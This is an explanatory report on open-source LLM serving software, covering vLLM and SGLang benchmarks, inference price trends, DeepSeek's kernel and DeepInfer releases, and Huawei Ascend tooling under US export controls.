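In 2026, the vLLM team also claimed first place on a leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI services. DigitalOcean, a cloud provider, had used vLLM to run several open-weight models on Nvidia's latest chips. Its service produced up to 230 tokens per second for each user of DeepSeek V3.2, more than four times as many as most rivals. It also ranked first of 12 providers for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 397B. Artificial Analysis collected the leaderboard data in May, but DigitalOcean published the benchmarks, and engineers from vLLM, Nvidia, Red Hat and the start-up Inferact helped build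 the service.

The most general improvement was merging small kernels. DeepSeek V3.2 had been launching about 33 of them in each layer, and starting them took longer than running them. Merging them made the engine 1.28 times as fast for a single user. The team says it has added this work to the public version of vLLM or is about to, so other providers can use it.

The team went too far in concluding from these results that the fastest inference in the world is open source. The leaderboard compares companies that serve the same open-weight model, so it cannot rank vLLM against the private engines that OpenAI or Anthropic use for their own models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology*, the benchmarks measure what customers experience, not a chip's maximum performance, so a provider can rank first by using better chips or putting fewer users on each server.

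Speed for one user is also a poor guide to cost. If the eight B300s that produced 234 tokens per second had served only one user, a million tokens would have cost $28, even at $3 per GPU-hour. Commercial providers share their servers among many users, but faster service for each user still means smaller batches and a higher price per token.

Speed rankings also don't measure whether the answers are equally good. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a test in which one open-weight OpenAI model's scores on a mathematics competition differed surprisingly between hosting companies. Researchers who report a score should therefore name the engine, its version and its settings as well as the model. Even one engine can give different answers to the same prompt, because batch size affects the order in which kernels add numbers. vLLM's plans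 include an option to remove this variation, which would help people repeat evaluations.

### What makes prices fall

The price of AI answers can fall for at least four reasons: better serving software, cheaper or faster chips, models that need less computation, and smaller profit margins. Isolating the effect of software requires keeping the chip and the model the same.

vLLM's rise from 1,500 to 2,200 tokens per second comes close to such a test, and it cut the cost of decode by about a third. Patel and colleagues report that SGLang's output on B200s doubled at some speeds between October 2025 and February 2026, and that AMD nearly doubled its output on one DeepSeek test in under two months. On the older H200, Nvidia's own engine did not improve at all in four months, because it was already close to the chip's limit. Much of the gain from software thus comes from learning to use each new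 chip, and it slows as the chip ages.

The same happens with new models. In November 2026, SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* compared recent results with those from 30 to 60 days earlier on the same chip and model. Costs had fallen by 21 to 81 per cent in ten cases and risen by 7 per cent in one. Most of this change must have come from software and settings. These were mostly new models on new chips, though, so the results are not a reason to expect similar cuts every two months.

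Newer chips also raise throughput. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025), SGLang produced 7,583 tokens per second on each GB200, 2.7 times as many as on an H100. Customers' costs fall by less than the throughput gain implies, because newer chips cost more to rent. If a GB200 cost twice as much per hour, the saving per token would be 26 per cent. The throughput gain can be far larger for prefill. vLLM's *DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300* reports that each GB300 had eight times the prefill throughput of an H200 when running DeepSeek R1.

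A model's design can affect the cost of running it more than vLLM or SGLang can. Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion of its parameters for each token, while DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion, so Llama does about 11 times as much arithmetic per token. No serving software could have made up that difference by running Llama more efficiently.

Margins are the hardest part to observe because providers rarely publish their costs. A company may sell below cost to attract customers, or charge several times its cost while it has no competitors. When many companies host the same open-weight model, they have to compete on price, and good free serving engines make it easier for new hosts to enter the market.

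Estimates of the overall trend depend on whether one measures the price per token or the cost per question. In March 2025, Epoch AI looked at the price per token of the cheapest model that reached a given score on various tests. It found that this price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, with a median of 50. But newer models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. A model priced at $10 per million tokens that uses 500 tokens costs half a cent per question, the same as a model priced at $1 that uses 5,000.

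In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by measuring the cost of completing a whole benchmark. They found that the price of a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. To estimate how much of this came from better algorithms, they looked only at open models, where competition should keep margins low, and divided out the falling price of hardware. The remaining decline was a factor of about 3 a year.

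Price per task is the better measure for someone who wants work done, and by that measure the decline is much slower than Epoch's median. vLLM and SGLang account for only part of the remaining threefold gain, which also includes the effect of smaller and better-trained models. A lower price for a fixed task does not necessarily lower customers' bills, because they may switch to newer models that reason for longer.

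### Who pays for free engines

SGLang's developers acknowledged gifts from companies including Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Samsung. As the engines became more important, companies also began to contribute engineers. By December 2025, vLLM had 1,969 contributors and had received more than 950 changes in the previous month. Meta, LinkedIn and Mistral were using it.

Most of these companies benefit directly from this work. Nvidia and AMD sell more chips if popular engines run well on them, Red Hat sells support to businesses, and cloud providers can serve more customers with each GPU. AMD long kept many of its improvements in a separate version of the software, and Patel and colleagues pressed it to move them into the public version, where ordinary users would get them.

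Investors have also funded companies founded by the engines' developers. Inferact, started by vLLM's creators, announced in January 2026 that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $800 million. That month, TechCrunch reported that SGLang's developers had formed RadixArk, a company valued at about $400 million. The money pays for full-time work that students and volunteers could not sustain. It also gives the founders a reason to reserve some improvements for paying customers. So far, Inferact's engineers have put much of their work into the public engine. If they stopped, others could continue from the existing code.

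Open serving software spreads engineering skill unusually widely. Unlike NCCLX, vLLM is useful at any scale, from a student's single GPU to a cloud company's thousands. Reinforcement learning uses the same engines, so better serving software also makes reasoning models cheaper to train.

### One flaw in many products

Mistakes also spread when code is widely shared. In November 2025, the security company Oligo reported that several inference engines, including vLLM, SGLang and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, handled incoming data in the same unsafe way. Developers had copied code from one project to another. Meta had already fixed the fault in its own software, but the fix did not reach the copies.

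The maintainers of a shared library can fix a fault once and ask everyone to update, but if developers have pasted the code into their own projects, somebody has to find and repair every copy. Companies that maintain a private version of an engine may also wait months to adopt a public fix. An inference engine handles users' prompts and has the model's weights in memory, so an attacker who controlled it might steal either.

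Keeping the engines closed would not remove such mistakes, and Oligo's researchers could trace this one across companies because they could read the code. But attackers can read it too, and they can learn from a public fix where to look in products that have not yet installed it. Operators can reduce the risk by tracking the open code they use, installing fixes quickly, and keeping the engine's internal connections off the public internet.

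## DeepSeek's infrastructure releases, from Open Source Week to DeepInfer

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, wrote some of the kernels and communication code that vLLM and SGLang now depend on. It became widely known in January 2025 for R1, an open-weight reasoning model built on its V3 model. The following month, it published parts of the software behind both models in what it called Open Source Week. The inference engine that joined these parts stayed private until October 2026, when DeepSeek released much of an engine under the name DeepInfer.

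### One release a day

DeepSeek (2025) called the code "humble building blocks of our online service", released it over five days, and then described the whole serving system.

| Date in 2025 | Release | Purpose | Speed reported by DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | FlashMLA | Attention during decode | 3,000 gigabytes or 580 trillion operations per second on an H800 |
| 25 February | DeepEP | Traffic between experts | None in the announcement |
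| 26 February | DeepGEMM | 8-bit matrix multiplication | Over 1,350 trillion operations per second |
| 27 February | DualPipe and EPLB | Pipeline scheduling and load balancing | None in the announcement |
| 28 February | 3FS and Smallpond | Storage and data processing | 6.6 tebibytes per second from 180 servers |
| 1 March | System overview | Description of the V3 and R1 service | 73,700 input or 14,800 output tokens per second per server |

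FlashMLA works with the compressed KV cache that DeepSeek designed for its models and reads it in blocks of 64 tokens, much as vLLM's PagedAttention does. The kernel uses about 90 per cent of the H800's memory bandwidth when memory is the bottleneck, and reaches 59 per cent of the chip's peak 16-bit throughput when arithmetic is.

DeepGEMM multiplies matrices of 8-bit numbers, which can take at most 256 values. Scaling a whole matrix to fit one very large entry may therefore round many small entries to zero. DeepSeek instead gives each small block its own scale, so a large entry affects only its own block. DeepGEMM combines the scaled results in 32-bit arithmetic. It compiles a kernel for the exact matrix size when a program needs one, which keeps its core code to about 300 lines, short enough for an engineer to read in an afternoon.

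EPLB copies busy experts so that several GPUs can share their work. Suppose four experts receive 500, 300, 100 and 100 tokens, and two GPUs hold two experts each. The most even split gives one GPU 600 tokens and the other 400. If each GPU has room for three experts, each can hold copies of the two busiest experts and one of the other two, and each then processes 500 tokens. Without the copies, the work would take 20 per cent longer.

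3FS is a file system that combines the solid-state drives of many servers into one store. DeepSeek uses it for training data, checkpoints and old KV caches, and Smallpond processes data stored on it. DeepSeek reports that one server can read caches at over 40 gibibytes per second. V3's cache takes 70 kilobytes per token, so at that speed a server could fetch the cache for a 10,000-token prompt in under 20 milliseconds instead of computing it again.

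### DeepEP and the H800's slow links

Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with US export rules from October 2022, which limited how fast chips sold to China could exchange data. The H800 does AI arithmetic as fast as the H100, but its NVLink, which connects the GPUs in a server, carries 400 gigabytes per second instead of the H100's 900. That is 200 in each direction, of which about 160 is usable, according to Zhao and colleagues' paper on V3's hardware. Each GPU also has a network card that can send 50 gigabytes per second to other servers.

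Tensor parallelism needs fast links inside a server, so DeepSeek avoided it when training V3 and instead spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. Much of the traffic then crossed the network, which is even slower than the links inside a server, and the exchanges between experts took about as long as the computation.

DeepEP reduces this traffic by sending each token to a server only once. Suppose a token needs eight experts on four other servers, two on each. A simple program would send eight copies across the network. DeepEP sends four, and the GPU that receives each copy forwards it over NVLink to the GPUs that hold the experts. V3 represents a token as 7,168 numbers, so at one byte per number, sending four copies instead of eight cuts outgoing network traffic from 57 to 29 kilobytes per token in each layer. DeepEP then adds up the results from each server before sending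 them back as 16-bit numbers.

DeepSeek designed V3 to suit this method. The model's router sends each token to at most four servers. NVLink is about 3.2 times as fast as the network card, so a server can forward a token to about three GPUs in the time the network takes to deliver it. When a token's eight experts are spread over four servers, each server needs to forward it to only two GPUs on average. NVLink's reduced speed therefore slows these exchanges little, but another developer would need a similar router to get the same benefit.

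Moving data also occupies the GPU. During V3's training, 20 of each chip's 132 processing units were reserved for communication. DeepEP lets developers choose this number, because reserving too few units slows the transfers and reserving too many slows the arithmetic.

Decoding needs different kernels because each GPU sends small messages, and their delay matters more than their total size. DeepEP's low-latency kernels skip the forwarding step and send tokens directly over the network. They can also run a transfer in the background while all the processing units compute.

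Even so, the network limits how fast a user can receive an answer. Zhao and colleagues estimated this limit for GPUs that process 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to nine experts, the eight that the router chooses and one that every token uses, with one byte per number going out and two coming back. Each GPU then exchanges

32 × 9 × 7,000 × 3 bytes ≈ 6 megabytes

which takes 121 microseconds at 50 gigabytes per second. The GPU alternates between two batches so that it can compute one while sending the other, which makes 242 microseconds per layer, or 14.8 milliseconds for V3's 61 layers. A user could therefore receive at most about 67 tokens per second, even if the arithmetic took no time at all.

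### DualPipe

During training, DualPipe overlaps the same traffic with computation. While a GPU waits for the tokens of one micro-batch, it can work on another micro-batch, because the two do not depend on each other.

DualPipe therefore pairs the forward pass of one micro-batch with the backward pass of another. It divides each pass into four stages: computing attention, sending tokens to the experts, running the experts, and returning their results. While the GPU computes attention for one micro-batch, the network carries tokens for the other. If communication takes as long as computation, overlapping the two completely would nearly halve the time for each step.

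DualPipe gets enough of these pairs by feeding micro-batches into the pipeline from both ends. V3's pipeline had 16 stages. The first GPU holds stages 1 and 16, the second holds 2 and 15, and so on, so one stream of micro-batches can travel in each direction. The pipeline must therefore store two copies of the model. DeepSeek had enough memory for this because the experts make up most of V3 and each GPU held only a small share of them.

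DualPipe also shortens the time that GPUs wait for one another. A backward pass does two jobs. It calculates the error signal for the previous stage, which is waiting for it, and the gradients for the stage's own weights, which can wait. DualPipe postpones some of the second job to fill gaps. Let f and b be the times for the forward and backward passes, w the part of b that can wait, and c the time for an overlapped pair. With p stages, the idle time falls from

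(p − 1)(f + b) to (p/2 − 1)(c + b − 3w)

With 16 stages, f = w = 1, b = 2 and c = 3, it falls from 45 units to 14.

DeepSeek published DualPipe as a schedule, and developers have to write the overlapping computation for their own models. It also published timing records from its training and inference systems, which show how communication and computation overlapped. These records are better evidence for the method than the description alone, although outsiders cannot confirm how typical they are.

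### A day of serving V3 and R1

DeepSeek used the same ideas to serve users, but with different layouts for prefill and decode. Its overview describes groups of 32 GPUs for prefill and 144 for decode, with the experts spread across each group. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* explains that the main advantage is a larger batch. If one GPU served 64 users by itself, each of the 256 experts would receive only two tokens per step on average, and the GPU would spend most of its time reading weights. In a group of 144 such GPUs, each expert would receive an average of 288 tokens per step.

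DeepSeek published figures for one 24-hour period. According to The Decoder, the service handled 608 billion input tokens, of which 56.3 per cent came from a cache, and produced 168 billion output tokens. Each prefill server handled an average of 73,700 input tokens per second, including cached ones, and each decode server produced an average of 14,800 output tokens per second. At those speeds, handling the day's traffic takes about 95 prefill servers and 131 decode servers, or 226 in total.

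The costs fit this number. The News' *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential* reports that DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour and put its daily cost at $87,072. That pays for an average of 1,814 GPUs, or just under 227 servers. The speeds, traffic and costs are therefore consistent, though all of them come from DeepSeek.

The revenue was theoretical because DeepSeek priced every token at R1's rates, as if a customer had paid for it. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* lists the rates.

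| Tokens | Amount | Price per million | Theoretical revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 342 billion | $0.14 | $48,000 |
| Other input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,000 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $368,000 |

The total is about $562,000, or $475,000 after costs. DeepSeek called this a profit margin of 545 per cent because it divided the profit by costs. Most companies divide by revenue, which would give 85 per cent.

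DeepSeek said its actual revenue was "substantially lower" because the website and app were free, V3 cost less than R1, and customers paid less at off-peak times. The costs also left out research and training, as Capital Brief notes. Still, DeepSeek would have covered the assumed rent by collecting 16 per cent of the theoretical revenue.

Another host might have had higher costs even with the same software. At night, DeepSeek moved spare servers to research and training and stopped counting them as a cost of the service. The service used 278 servers at its peak. A host that rented this many all day would have paid about $107,000, or 23 per cent more than DeepSeek counted.

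### How vLLM and SGLang used the code

Engineers started adding DeepSeek's releases to public engines within weeks. On 19 March 2025, Red Hat, whose engineers help develop vLLM, still listed FlashMLA support as unfinished. It reported two large improvements for R1. Support for the compressed cache had raised the number of tokens that fit in memory from 67,000 to 650,000, and predicting several tokens at once had made answers up to 20 per cent faster when there were few users. Both came from the design of DeepSeek's model, though, and engineers could have implemented them without the February code.

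LMSYS reported in May 2025 that SGLang's developers had tested the released code more directly, using DeepEP, DeepGEMM and EPLB to replicate DeepSeek's serving system on 96 H100s. vLLM also used DeepSeek's kernels for its December 2025 result. The table gives speeds per eight GPUs.

| System | Chip | Input tokens per second | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's service, February 2025 | H800 | 73,700, or about 32,200 without cached tokens | 14,800 |
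| SGLang, May 2025 | H100 | 52,300 | 22,300 |
| vLLM, December 2025 | H200 | Not reported | 17,600 |

The tests do not show that the public engines were better than DeepSeek's. DeepSeek reported an average over a day of real traffic, with about 5,000 tokens of context for each token produced, while SGLang's developers used 2,000-token prompts and could keep every GPU busy. The H100 and H200 also have faster NVLink than the H800, so neither test shows how well DeepEP overcomes the H800's slow links. But SGLang's result makes DeepSeek's figures believable, and its developers achieved it in about two months.

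vLLM's developers credited the December speed gain mainly to changes other than DeepSeek's code, so it is unknown how much that code alone sped up vLLM. Measuring the contribution of DeepEP and DeepGEMM would require running the same version of vLLM with other communication and matrix kernels.

The libraries remained in use as the models changed. In April 2026, LMSYS (2026) announced support for DeepSeek-V4 on the day of its release, using FlashMLA for attention, DeepGEMM for matrix arithmetic and DeepEP for expert traffic. Outsiders also improved on the originals. EPLB decides where to put copies of busy experts, but demand for each expert changes from one batch to the next. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) describes two additions. LPLB solves a small optimization problem to divide tokens among the copies, and Waterfill balances the work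 of the expert that every token uses.

### Why DeepSeek kept its engine private in 2025

In April 2025, DeepSeek explained why it would not publish the engine itself. Its engineers had started with a fork of vLLM, a copy they changed separately, and adapted it so heavily to their own models that other people would have found it hard to extend. The engine also relied on DeepSeek's internal tools for managing its cluster. According to *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services* (Riley, 2026), the company also said that maintaining a large open project was too much for "a small research team focused on developing better models".

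These reasons are plausible. vLLM's developers were already replacing the design DeepSeek had started from, and they removed the last code of the original engine later that year. They could not have merged an old, heavily changed copy into the new version without rewriting much of it. DeepSeek instead promised to contribute individual features and to work with existing projects before launching new models. This probably helped more people than releasing the whole engine would have, because vLLM and SGLang already had users and maintainers.

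DeepSeek also had a commercial reason to keep the engine private, although it did not cite one. Anyone could host V3 and R1, so efficient serving was one of DeepSeek's few advantages over other hosts. The February releases had already given away much of that advantage, which suggests that secrecy was not DeepSeek's main concern.

### DeepInfer

DeepSeek published DeepInfer on 20 October 2026 under a licence that allows commercial use. Like the earlier engine, it began mainly as an adaptation of vLLM. PyTorchKR's *DeepInfer* (2026) reports that DeepSeek also took ideas from SGLang and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. The repository combines DeepSeek's kernels with code for spreading experts over many GPUs, scheduling requests, speculative decoding, and making answers follow a required format.

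It supports one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. It does not support the older Hopper generation, which includes the H800s that DeepSeek used in 2025. Riley notes that all the published benchmarks ran on Nvidia chips.

One of DeepInfer's largest savings in computation depends on the design of its model. HelixML's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) describes 20 encoder layers, which read the prompt with 8 billion active parameters per token, and 20 decoder layers used in producing the answer, with 16 billion active parameters per token. According to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* (2026), each layer keeps detailed results only for the latest 128 tokens and uses a compressed record of the rest. DeepInfer therefore runs only the last 128 tokens of a prompt through the decoder layers. DeepSeek says this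 nearly halves the total computation for processing the prompt, known as prefill.

DeepInfer also makes speculative decoding less wasteful. After the small model guesses five tokens, a component called a confidence head estimates which the main model will accept, and the main model checks only the most likely ones. This reduces the number of guesses it checks per step from five to an average of 3.5. DeepSeek estimates that this raises throughput by 4 to 7 per cent at its usual load.

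Some parts of the release make results easier to check. On Nvidia's chips, DeepInfer can give the same answer to a prompt regardless of which other requests are in the batch. DeepSeek also released deepseek-recipe, a program that converts customers' requests into the tokens the model processes. Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption* (2026) reports that deepseek-recipe follows the same logic as DeepSeek's own service. If other hosts use it, that will remove one reason the same model gets different scores on different hosts.

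DeepSeek left out much of what an online service needs:

- the system that stores and retrieves KV caches
- the components that run image processing, prefill and decode on separate machines
- the program that balances requests among copies of the model

The code runs only offline, on a batch of prompts that the operator supplies, and has no server to accept customers' requests. PyTorchKR recommends vLLM or SGLang for anyone who wants to offer V4.1-Flash to the public, since both already support it. SGLang added support in September, more than a month before DeepInfer appeared. DeepSeek says its cache and load-balancing code is too closely tied to its internal systems to publish yet, but it has described how both work. It also says the published code includes most of the engine features needed to separate prefill and decode.

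### Can anyone repeat the production figures?

DeepSeek says that one cluster running DeepInfer serves 155 trillion tokens a day, or about 1.8 billion a second. That is about 200 times the 776 billion tokens that its whole service handled on the day it described in 2025.

Much of the increase may come from reusing old results. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka modellerini daha ucuza çalıştıran altyapı açık kaynak oldu* reports that 96 per cent of requests draw on cached data, which DeepSeek can keep for more than 72 hours. If 96 per cent of the 155 trillion tokens also came from the cache, the GPUs would have processed only about 6 trillion. That is still a very large amount, but the total would then depend as much on the storage system as on the engine. PyTorchKR puts that storage at about 100 pebibytes, which at V3's 70 kilobytes per token would hold the cache for 1.6 trillion tokens. V4.1-Flash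 compresses its cache further, so the same space can hold more tokens.

An outsider with Blackwell GPUs can run DeepInfer on a fixed set of prompts and compare its speed with vLLM's. The smallest deployment that DeepSeek calls efficient uses 64 GPUs for prefill and 64 for decode, which would cost only $384 an hour at $3 per GPU. The outsider would first have to write the missing code that connects the two groups, and the result would partly depend on how well that code worked. A day after the release, Rai (2026) reported in *DeepSeek unveils open-source tool to cut AI operating costs for businesses* that nobody had yet benchmarked DeepInfer independently.

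The 155 trillion figure is much harder to reproduce. It depends on private software, a very large store of old caches, and customers who keep sending similar prompts, so releasing the complete code would not be enough. DeepSeek could make the claim easier to test by publishing an anonymous record of when requests arrived, how long they were, and how much text they shared. Others could then replay that pattern on a smaller cluster.

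The company also reports revenue of $38 per GPU-hour at its off-peak prices. Its theoretical revenue in 2025 works out at about $13 per GPU-hour, but the model, chips and prices have all changed since then. DonanımHaber points out that DeepSeek has not published the hardware, electricity and other costs needed to calculate how much of the $38 is profit.

### Why give it away?

DeepSeek's stated reasons for releasing its code have changed little. In 2025, it wrote of transparency and "community-driven innovation". When it released DeepInfer, it said it wanted to help others lower computing costs, use less energy and make AI more affordable. Cheaper serving would do all three, and SGLang's developers used the 2025 code, so there is some evidence for DeepSeek's explanation.

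The releases also serve DeepSeek's business. Thibault Jaigu, who runs the AI start-up Requesty, told Rai that DeepInfer makes DeepSeek's models easier to host, though hosts still need computing power and expertise. These hosts compete with DeepSeek's own service, but they also bring its models to customers who do not want to send their data to a company in China. Developers who use DeepSeek's designs then improve the software for those designs at no cost to DeepSeek.

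Key4Biz's *DeepSeek rilascia DeepInfer* reports that the US government recently banned DeepSeek's models from civilian federal agencies' computer systems. The Department of Homeland Security has also barred agencies from buying third-party services developed with the models. Running a DeepSeek model on American servers with open code would not get around the ban, because it applies to the model itself.

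DeepSeek's support for Huawei's Ascend chips suggests a strategic motive. According to ServerNews' *DeepSeek открыла исходный код DeepInfer* (2026), DeepSeek plans a data centre with at least 160,000 Ascend chips and is developing its own inference chip. If other companies run and improve the Ascend code, DeepSeek becomes less dependent on Nvidia. But it would have had to write that code for its own use anyway, and publishing code for both kinds of chip also helps Nvidia's customers.

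DeepSeek may have withheld its cache and load-balancing systems for technical or commercial reasons. They probably are hard to separate from its cluster, and they are also among the parts that would most help a rival match its costs. Global Times reports that DeepSeek will publish inference code for future models in DeepInfer. The technical explanation will be more plausible if DeepSeek also releases the withheld systems once it has separated them from its internal tools.

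### The training code that remains private

DeepSeek has published much less of its training software. Its list of infrastructure releases includes no training framework, although its V3 report says its engineers wrote one from scratch, called HAI-LLM, and used it to train the model. DeepEP, DeepGEMM and DualPipe are parts of such a system, but they do not load the data, update the weights or restart a run after a failure. Smallpond can process text at large scale, but it does not include the filters or the data DeepSeek used for V3. DeepSeek also did not publish the code and data behind R1's reinforcement learning. Hugging Face started a project called Open-R1 in January 2025 to rebuild them.

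These gaps matter most to someone who wants to check how DeepSeek made its models. A company with thousands of GPUs can use DeepEP inside Megatron Core, which comes close to the training speed DeepSeek reported for V3. Outsiders have also written training code for DeepSeek's designs. LMSYS announced that Miles, an open reinforcement learning framework, supported DeepSeek-V4 on the day the model came out. Someone who wanted to repeat V3's training could use any of these tools, but could not obtain the 14.8 trillion tokens of text that DeepSeek trained it on.

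## Huawei's Ascend chips: open software under export controls

DeepSeek wrote DeepEP for the H800, an Nvidia chip with slow links, because US export rules kept chips with faster links out of China. Nineteen months later it published a version for Ascend, Huawei's family of AI chips. The original helped DeepSeek get more work from the Nvidia chips it could buy, while the Ascend version is supposed to help Chinese companies do without Nvidia's chips. The releases therefore support different claims about software and export controls, which people often confuse.

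Either claim could be true without the other. A lab might write excellent code for its Nvidia GPUs and still find Ascend unusable. Ascend might also become easy to use while Huawei made too few chips for it to matter.

### The chips Chinese companies can get

The United States began restricting sales of advanced GPUs and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and has since changed the rules many times. *Two Can Play at That Game* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that US officials agreed in January 2026 to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 case by case. Chinese customs officers received orders that month to block the chip, and Beijing told companies to buy Nvidia's products only for their operations abroad. By April, Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales in China. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* adds that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips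 are not directly available in China, although smugglers bring in modest quantities.

Efficient software for Nvidia's chips therefore helps Chinese companies mainly with GPUs they already own or use in other countries. It clearly works on those GPUs, since DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s at a slightly higher speed per GPU than Nvidia's own public framework later reached on H100s, which have better links between GPUs. But software cannot add chips or replace those that wear out, so Chinese companies need a domestic supplier, and the largest is Huawei.

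### What it costs to leave CUDA

A lab that moves from Nvidia to Ascend can keep its model's design and most of its PyTorch code, but it has to replace the kernels and the communication code. An Ascend chip has one kind of core for multiplying matrices and another for the remaining arithmetic, with separate units that copy data between memories. A fast kernel keeps all of these busy at once, so code organized around the threads of an Nvidia GPU is of little use as a starting point.

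The launch of DeepSeek-V4 in April 2026 showed how much work it can take to run a new model well on a given chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, DeepSeek let Huawei's engineers optimize the model before its release but did not give Nvidia or AMD the same access. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) found that vLLM and SGLang still ran the large version, V4-Pro, on Nvidia's chips on the first day. On AMD's MI355X, each user got only one or two tokens per second, because much of the model fell back on slow general-purpose code. AMD's engineers then wrote proper kernels and raised throughput more than a hundredfold in about a month.

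Ports can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Nvidia's own engine, TensorRT-LLM, had a kernel written for tokens represented by 4,096 numbers, but V4-Pro uses 7,168. A check in the program therefore rejected the model, and Nvidia's engineers removed the check instead of fixing the kernel. Shan and colleagues report that for more than a week, the engine's default settings produced invalid text when running V4-Pro.

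vLLM changes constantly, so the maintainers of *vllm_ascend*, the add-on that runs it on Huawei's chips, have to keep adapting their code even after a port succeeds. They have automated the routine steps and use a coding agent for harder ones, such as working out what changed in vLLM and why a test now fails.

TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools* cites Epoch AI's finding that Huawei sends teams of engineers to large customers such as Baidu and Tencent to move their training code from CUDA and keep it running. The article also reports complaints about CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, including one from a Huawei researcher who called Ascend chips difficult and unstable to use with it. Small companies without Baidu's budget probably cannot get the same help from Huawei's engineers.

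### CANN and TileLang

CANN contains a compiler, ready-made kernels, communication libraries and the runtime that launches work on a chip. In August 2025, Huawei announced that it would open CANN's source code. The next month it said it would publish most of CANN but open only the interfaces of the compiler and the virtual instruction set. Nvidia and Google also keep the layers nearest their chips largely closed.

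Anyone can now read and change several parts of CANN. *SHMEM*, one of its communication libraries, gives the chips in a group matching regions of memory, so one chip can write directly into another's memory. A July 2026 version extended support for the Ascend 950, Huawei's current generation. *Quick Start*, a guide to another CANN repository, explains how outsiders can compile the source, test it and contribute changes. They still have to install Huawei's driver, toolkit and kernel packages separately.

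With the source code, a developer can find out why a kernel is slow without waiting for Huawei's engineers. Writing a new kernel is still hard. To make it easier, a team at Peking University developed TileLang, a kernel language published in January 2025. Like OpenAI's Triton, it lets programmers write Python-like code for whole blocks of numbers and leaves the chip-specific details to the compiler. DeepSeek's version of FlashAttention took about 80 lines in TileLang and more than 500 in CUDA, according to OhmyNews' *엔비디아와 다른 길을 가겠다는 화웨이의 선언*.

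A TileLang kernel runs only on chips that have a compiler backend, the part of the compiler that produces instructions for a particular chip. Developers published the first Ascend backend in September 2025, with support from Huawei and Peking University. SourcePulse's *tilelang-ascend by tile-ai* notes that they tested it mainly on older Ascend chips. *Tilelang-ascend*, a development version, can generate code in Huawei's kernel language, Ascend C, or go through an intermediate form that other open compilers can also use. Developers added kernels for DeepSeek-V4 to it the day that model launched.

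DeepSeek presents TileLang as the foundation of an independent Chinese software ecosystem. In Reuters' *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026), DeepSeek calls it "a simpler programming model" than CUDA. But TileLang also works on Nvidia's chips, and AMD's engineers used it for some of the kernels in their hundredfold improvement. It makes it easier to switch away from any chip company, including Huawei. TechRadar suggests that about half a dozen Chinese chipmakers are standardizing on TileLang, which would make it as useful to Huawei's domestic rivals as to Huawei.

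### The libraries of September 2026

On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek published two new libraries and several updates developed with Huawei's support. According to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*, DeepGEMM-Ascend multiplies matrices of 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, and DeepEP-Ascend carries tokens to their experts and returns the results in both training and serving. DeepSeek also announced native TileLang support for the Ascend 950 and Ascend code for existing projects such as FlashMLA.

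The new libraries keep the interfaces of DeepSeek's Nvidia versions. An engine that calls DeepGEMM to multiply two matrices can import a package of the same name on Ascend and make much the same call, although the code behind it is entirely different. Developers can therefore change fewer lines and maintain one version of their program for both kinds of chip. They still have to tune it for each, because the best batch size or number of chips per expert group on a GB200 may work poorly on an Ascend.

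Few people can use the libraries yet because both require the Ascend 950 series, and DeepEP-Ascend also needs a particular kind of connection between the chips. Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 of its large AI systems to more than 370 customers by September, according to Mint's *Huawei’s Plan to Become China’s Nvidia*, but systems with older chips cannot run the new code. Their owners can use an earlier, separate library from the SGLang project, also called *DeepEP-Ascend*.

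The published speeds are also hard to check. TechRadar reports that DeepSeek measured them on a proof-of-concept kit that is not a public release, so a customer who buys a 950 may not get the same results.

Early interest was low. When TechRadar looked, 515 GitHub users had bookmarked DeepGEMM-Ascend with a star, compared with 8,522 for DeepGEMM. DeepEP-Ascend had 224 stars, and DeepEP had more than 10,200. These counts are weak evidence of the libraries' value, because the Nvidia versions had been public for a year and a half longer and many more people own the chips they run on. A few large Chinese companies could also run DeepEP-Ascend on tens of thousands of chips while adding only a handful of stars.

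### DeepSeek's production figures

On 1 December, DeepSeek updated DeepInfer, its open inference engine, with the Ascend code it uses to serve DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It also published measurements from that afternoon's busiest period for Huawei's 950DT chip and an unnamed competing chip. HK01's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰推理代碼 罕見披露國產晶片真實性能及收入* gives both sets of measurements and says people in the industry generally believe the competing chip is Nvidia's B200 or GB200.

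| | Ascend 950DT | Unnamed rival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait for the first token | 277 ms | 205 ms | 35% longer on Ascend |
| Output speed for each user | 138 tokens per second | 239 tokens per second | 42% slower |
| Revenue per card-hour | 118 yuan | 318 yuan | 63% lower |

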